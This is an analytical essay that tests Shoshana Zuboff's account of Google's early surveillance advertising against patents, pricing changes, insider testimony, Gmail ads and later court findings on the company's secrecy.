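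But a company can patent a method without ever using it. The inventors write that their invention "may involve" certain methods and that profile information "may be inferred". Zuboff presents these possibilities as fact when she writes that Google compiled new data sets and that its search engine used the techniques with every query. Google received the patent only in 2016. Google Patents lists two similar applications as abandoned, *Results based personalization of advertisements in a search engine* (2005) and *Content-targeted advertising using collected user behavior data* (2005). Google may still have used the methods they describe.

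The 2003 application counts against the claim that Google was already targeting individuals in 2002. The inventors write that "there is a need" to make advertisements more relevant to the user who submitted a request, and they criticize systems that rely on keywords or page content. Zuboff attributes those systems to Google's competitors, but AdWords relied on keywords and AdSense on page content. Patent law gives another reason for doubt. Levy explains that GoTo lost the chance to patent its auction because it did not apply within a year of making the invention public. Google would have risked the same loss if it had been openly using the profile method before the end of 2002.

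Google announced profile-based advertising on March 11, 2009. Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009) presented the change as a way to make ads more relevant and more profitable for advertisers and publishers. Susan Wojcicki, the Google vice president whose explanation Crain quotes, said the company had until then chosen ads "based mainly on what your interests are at a specific moment". Google would now also record categories of interest, such as gardening or pets, for each browser based on the pages it visited.

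The same day, Google told the websites in its AdSense program, in *Driving monetization with ads that reach the right audience* (2009), that advertisers had previously targeted ads by the subject of a page or by the site, and would now also be able to reach people who had visited the advertiser's own website. A textbook chapter, *Profiling and Privacy*, reports that Google had not used tracking cookies on its AdSense network before, and that it started with about 30 broad interest categories and 600 narrower ones.

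The announcement would make little sense if Google had been targeting all its advertisements at individuals since 2002. It does not rule out some earlier personalization, because Wojcicki said "mainly", and Google may have introduced parts of the 2003 proposals in the intervening years. The 2009 service also covered only partner websites and YouTube, not the advertisements beside Google's search results, where Zuboff says individual targeting began.

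Gmail weakens Crain's contrast between context and surveillance. When Google introduced the email service in April 2004, it placed advertisements beside people's messages, and software chose them by analyzing what the messages said. In a Carnegie Council talk, *In the Plex* (2011), Levy recalls that users worried someone at Google was reading their mail, and the company answered that only algorithms did so. These advertisements were contextual, but because the context was private correspondence, Google could use very personal material to sell advertising without building a profile. Crain is therefore too generous in describing Google's success before 2007 as free of consumer surveillance.

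### Two senses of behavioral surplus

Zuboff could give up the claim about individual profiles and still defend much of her theory. Google predicted clicks from records of what its users had done, and used the predictions to make money from advertisers. Those records are behavioral surplus in an aggregate sense, since they describe how users as a group respond to an advertisement. In February 2002, Traffick's *Pass Out the Cigars for Google’s New Baby* was already calling the new ranking "a hybrid of user tracking and bid amounts". Battelle, in *The Search*, describes paid search as the first commercial use of the Database of Intentions, his term for the accumulated record of what people search for. But he credits Google's competitors as well as Google, and one of them, Overture, ranked its advertisers without needing to predict clicks.

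The change in pricing is better evidence for Zuboff's account than any of the remarks she quotes. In October 2000, every advertiser paid the same price for a given place on the page, so Google earned no more from a thousand showings when it put a popular advertisement first. The click-through rate served mainly to keep useless advertisements away from users. Once Google charged by the click, in February 2002, it could use the same rate to identify which advertisement would bring in the most money. In the earlier example, if A raised its bid to $2.00, its yield would rise to $20 and Google would put it above B, even though users were three times as likely to click on B. Google had begun to use a record of behavior to increase its own revenue, much as Zuboff describes, in the year she calls the watershed.

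Google's defenders could say that the data still helped users because relevant advertisements are part of the service. Levy reports that Google repeatedly compared people who saw advertisements with people who saw none, and that those who saw them usually searched more. Google concluded that its advertisements made people happy. The experiment is weak evidence of satisfaction, because people also search more when they haven't found what they want. The example of A's higher bid is a stronger reason to doubt this defense, because it shows that Google would sometimes put revenue ahead of what users were more likely to click.

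The claim about aggregate data cannot support all the conclusions Zuboff draws from it. She writes that Google could know what "a particular individual in a particular time and place was thinking, feeling, and doing", and that it overrode people's right to decide what to reveal. Google could not learn anything about an individual searcher from a click-through rate of 3 percent. Both of Zuboff's objections depend on individual profiles, which Google's engineers were proposing in 2003 and which the company announced as an advertising service in 2009.

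Zuboff also says that Google took data it had used only to improve search and began using it for advertisers. Clicks on advertisements do not fit this description, because they did not exist until Google sold advertising and Google had never used them to improve search results. A company can use the same data for both advertising and search. Her claim would fit better if Google had applied older data, such as corrected spellings and clicks on search results, to AdWords, but she gives no example of this from 2000 to 2002. Levy writes that Google later expanded the score to include an advertisement's relevance to the keyword and the quality of the advertiser's page. Google may well have judged relevance with methods it had learned from watching people search. If so, it was using some of what it had learned from users to sell advertisements, even without profiling any of them.

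## What Google kept secret, and from whom

Google may have deliberately kept some of its uses of personal data out of its sales material. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, Zuboff argues that secrecy was "baked into the cake" of surveillance capitalism from the start. She reasons that users would have objected if they had known how Google was using their data, so the business depended on their not knowing.

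Zuboff's first piece of evidence is Eric Schmidt's phrase "hiding strategy", for which she cites page 69 of Steven Levy's *In the Plex*. She writes that Google told its employees not to discuss its methods or confirm rumors about its revenue. She also cites Douglas Edwards, who recalled that Larry Page opposed anything that might "reveal our technological secrets or stir the privacy pot". Page also questioned a lobby screen that showed visitors live searches, and he "tried to kill" Google Zeitgeist, a summary of the year's search trends. John Battelle, who followed the company from 2002 to 2004, complained of its "alienating and unnecessary secrecy and isolation".

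Zuboff grants that there are always "sound business reasons for hiding the location of your gold mine", and that secrecy helped Google against its competitors. But she thinks those reasons only partly explain the secrecy. How much they explain depends on what Google was hiding in each case.

### Revenue and profit

The "hiding strategy" seems to have been about money. Levy writes that "the hiding ended on April 1, 2004", when Google had to open its accounts to the bankers who hoped to handle its sale of shares (page 70 of his book, quoted in *Google in the Plex*, a blog's collection of extracts). George Reyes, the chief financial officer, first showed them slides with respectable profits. He then apologized for putting up the wrong slide and showed the real figures, which were more than twice as high. Levy also writes that after AdWords took off, Google's "biggest problem was hiding how much"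 it made (quoted in a reader's notes on *In the Plex*).

Zuboff's remark about rumors of money fits this account. Her evidence that the strategy also covered methods is weaker. She describes those methods in patent lawyers' language, taken from the 2003 application on user profiles, which does not show what Schmidt told his staff.

Google hid its revenue well. In April 2002, according to the article that Deseret News reprinted, competitors estimated its sales at $15 million to $25 million a quarter. Its net revenue for the first quarter was $41.9 million. In May 2003, Knight Ridder's *The bottom line at Google* reported industry guesses of $400 million to $700 million for the year. Revenue for 2003 came to $962 million, even on the lower, net basis. Google did say that it had been making money since December 2000, so it was mainly hiding the size of its success.

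Google had good reason to hide this from competitors. Haley (2003), in *Why Google is Trading Privacy for Cash*, called the secrecy "a tactical advantage over public rivals", which had to publish their results. In July 2003, Yahoo agreed to buy Overture for $1.6 billion, and at about the same time Microsoft approached Google about a partnership or purchase. Vora (2007), in *Discussion Report*, a student's summary of Battelle's book, says that reports of Google's success in 2003 alerted Microsoft and Yahoo to how serious a competitor it had become. When Google filed its prospectus in April 2004, Battelle (2004) noticed that it listed those two companies as its first risk and was full of details useful to competitors.

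Zuboff quotes two other remarks by Schmidt that are also about competition. He told would-be competitors that the scale of Google's search operation was "a very serious barrier to entry". He also said that "you are better off winning softly", which Zuboff presents as part of the hiding strategy. In the original article, he was talking about manners. He said that companies like Google easily become arrogant, and that this makes people angrier as the company wins.

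### Technology and terms of business

Google was just as guarded about how its systems worked. In the summer of 2001 it switched to a substantially rewritten system for ranking search results and, by Levy's account, did not announce it. In 2002 an employee showed Levy the company's computers and gave him figures for its servers and searches. Google later refused to release figures of that kind.

Google kept secrets even from its business partners. When it launched AdSense, it gave most of each advertiser's payment to the website that carried the advertisement. Susan Wojcicki suggested not telling the websites their share, so that no competitor could advertise a better one. Gokul Rajaram, who worked on AdSense, called this "one of the single biggest painful things" for him, because people assumed that Google was being stingy. In May 2010 Google disclosed that websites received 68 percent,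 close to what analysts had long supposed. Levy writes that the announcement made people wonder why the figure had been secret.

The secrecy continued after the sale of shares. Search Engine Watch reports that in a later conversation Schmidt refused to say how much revenue came from search advertisements and how much from advertisements on other sites. He said competitors could use the figures to "reverse-engineer every aspect of the model", including its click-through rates.

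The two explanations overlap here, because a click-through rate is commercially valuable as a summary of what users have done. By hiding it from Microsoft, Google also hid from its users how much their behavior was worth, whether or not anyone intended that. Zuboff also argues that surveillance capitalism has redistributed privacy, since Google can decide what to disclose about itself while its users lose the right to decide what they disclose to Google. That imbalance would exist whatever Schmidt's motives were.

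### The collection and use of personal data

Edwards, who joined Google in 1999 as a marketing manager, is Zuboff's best witness. In the sentence she quotes, he says Page wanted secrecy both to protect Google's technology and to avoid a row over privacy that might "endanger our ability to gather data". The second reason is the motive Zuboff's argument requires, and it comes from someone who took part in the discussions. *Sign at Google* (2011), a New York Review of Books essay on several books about the company, quotes Edwards's recollection that Page would exclaim "Bastards!" when a blogger raised concerns about privacy.

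The lobby screen and the search trends also support her, since neither gave away any revenue and a competitor could have learned little from them, but they did show that Google could see what everyone was looking for. (Zuboff calls Zeitgeist a conference that summarized the trends. *Google worried?* (Lashinsky, 2007) describes the conference of that name as an annual event for advertising partners, so Page presumably objected to the published summaries.) Page does not seem to have got his way on either, which suggests that people inside Google disagreed about its policy of secrecy about data.

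Edwards describes the dispute in an interview with Big Think. He urged the company to be "very upfront" about its cookies and how long it kept them. The engineers answered that it wasn't that simple. Google could encrypt searches or strip out identifying details in various ways, and one engineer told him that ordinary users' eyes glazed over when the engineers tried to explain this. The engineers called themselves data hawks if they wanted to keep all the data and data doves if they wanted to make it anonymous. According to Zuboff, both founders were hawks. Edwards still believes that Google tried to be as careful as possible with the information it held.

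His example of what the hawks stood to lose is the spell-checker, which is part of the behavioral value reinvestment cycle that Zuboff considers fair. So Edwards confirms that Page wanted to keep the public from thinking about how much data Google gathered, but he does not say in these passages that Page was hiding the use of that data in advertising. Users might well have objected to a permanent record of their searches even if Google had used it only to correct their spelling.

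The 2002 New York Times article about the Carol Brady searches is better evidence of a commercial secret. Google's employees were happy to tell the reporter what they had found in the logs. But Zuboff notes that the newspaper described the company's executives as reluctant to share their thoughts on how it might make money from them. One would say only that there was "tremendous opportunity with this data". This shows that Google was open about having the data but said little about what it was for. It doesn't prove that Google feared its users' reaction, because companies rarely discuss unfinished plans.

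Google's book-scanning project makes Zuboff's explanation more plausible, because it shows that Google was evidently capable of hiding a practice from the people most likely to object. According to the New York Review essay, Google began scanning copyrighted books in secret, knowing that the copying bordered on illegal, and deceived publishers with whom it was building business relationships.

Zuboff also argues that the industry's vocabulary conceals what it does. "Digital exhaust" makes the data sound like waste that anyone may pick up, and "targeted" suggests only precision. She is persuasive that these words make the practice sound better than it is, but they did not hide it very well. Kenneth Cukier, the journalist she quotes on data exhaust, used the term while explaining that Google had found "gold dust" in it.

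### What a careful outsider could have known

Google published a good deal during these years. Its August 2000 privacy policy already discussed cookies and when Google would disclose them to third parties. In its *Privacy Policy* (2001), archived as covering January 2001 to July 2004, Google promised not to disclose account information except in limited circumstances, but said it might share totals, such as how many people had searched for "Mars Rover".

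Google's most striking disclosure concerned a browser toolbar it released in December 2000, just when Zuboff believes the founders were suspending their principles. The toolbar's advanced features reported the address of every page the user visited, which made it a very rich source of behavioral surplus. Google warned people during installation that "you may be sending information about the sites you visit to Google", as quoted in *Google tracker raises privacy issues* (2000). On the day of the release, someone in the MetaFilter discussion *Google Toolbar* (2000) asked whether this worried anybody. Critics at the website Google Watch later accused the company of distributing spyware and, as eWeek's *Is Google Invading Your Privacy?* reports, nominated it for a Big Brother Award.

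By the end of 2002, an attentive reader could have known that Google set cookies, studied its search logs, received browsing records from some toolbar users and ranked advertisements partly by clicks. In its 2004 prospectus, Google disclosed how much it earned and how heavily it relied on advertising. Its 2003 proposal for user profiles became public in 2005, when the patent application was published.

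The same reader would have struggled to find out how long Google kept a person's searches, whether it linked those searches to one another, or whether it used what it learned from them to choose advertisements. The dispute between Zuboff and Crain depends on these facts. According to the New York Review essay, Google's rise happened "more or less in plain sight", which is a fair description of the auction and the pricing but overstates how open Google was about the logs.

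The dispute over Gmail is a rough test of Zuboff's belief that users would have objected. Google launched the service the same day it showed the bankers its profits, and many people were upset to see advertisements beside their messages. A California legislator threatened to introduce a bill banning the practice, and Google sent Al Gore, then one of its advisers, to explain the system to her on a whiteboard. She agreed to change the bill. Levy, who tells this story in his Carnegie Council talk, *In the Plex*, says the episode made people realize how much Google must also know from their searches. Privacy advocates then demanded that Google keep no search logs, and it refused.

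The reaction supports Zuboff, since people did object once they could see what was happening. The launch fits her account less well. Google's staff had discussed the likely worry beforehand and thought it would be enough to answer that only software read the mail. If Google's main concern had been to keep users from noticing, it would probably not have put the advertisements beside their emails. Levy suggests a different failing in the prologue to his book, reprinted in WBUR's *Life 'In The Plex'*. He writes that Google "seemed to have a blind spot" about the effects of its technology on privacy. Page's worries about the lobby screen show that he saw at least some of the problem. The founders probably expected trouble over the amount of data they collected, but underestimated it when they were proud of the product.

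### Former insiders and the later court record

Most of the testimony from people who worked at Google predates Zuboff's book, including Edwards's memoir and Levy's interviews, which appeared in 2011. In *Google and privacy*, written after seven or eight years at the company, the engineer Matt Cutts argued that Google took more precautions with users' data than any other major search engine. He pointed out that it had gone to court to resist a government demand for search records and had decided to anonymize searches after 18 to 24 months. Cutts and Edwards both defend Google by arguing that it kept the data safe from others. Zuboff objects to what Google itself did with the data, and a company can guard its records closely while using them in ways its users never agreed to.

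Court findings about Google's record-keeping come from a much later period. In late 2008, as regulators examined an advertising deal with Yahoo and several lawsuits were under way, executives sent employees a confidential memo asking them to write carefully. telecomlive's *How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment* (2024) reports that they warned that regulators or competitors might seize on casual remarks. Google also let employees' chat messages disappear after a day unless someone saved them. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, sharply criticized these habits but declined to impose sanctions for them. In his September 2025 remedies ruling, he ordered Google to share some search and user-interaction data with competitors, which confirms that such data has competitive value.

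None of this can establish why Google was secretive in 2001. The memo came seven years after Schmidt arrived, and its authors worried about regulators, lawsuits and competitors, rather than about users learning how Google chose advertisements. The findings matter more for research on Google after 2008, because the lack of a frank internal message from those years is poor evidence that nobody wrote one.
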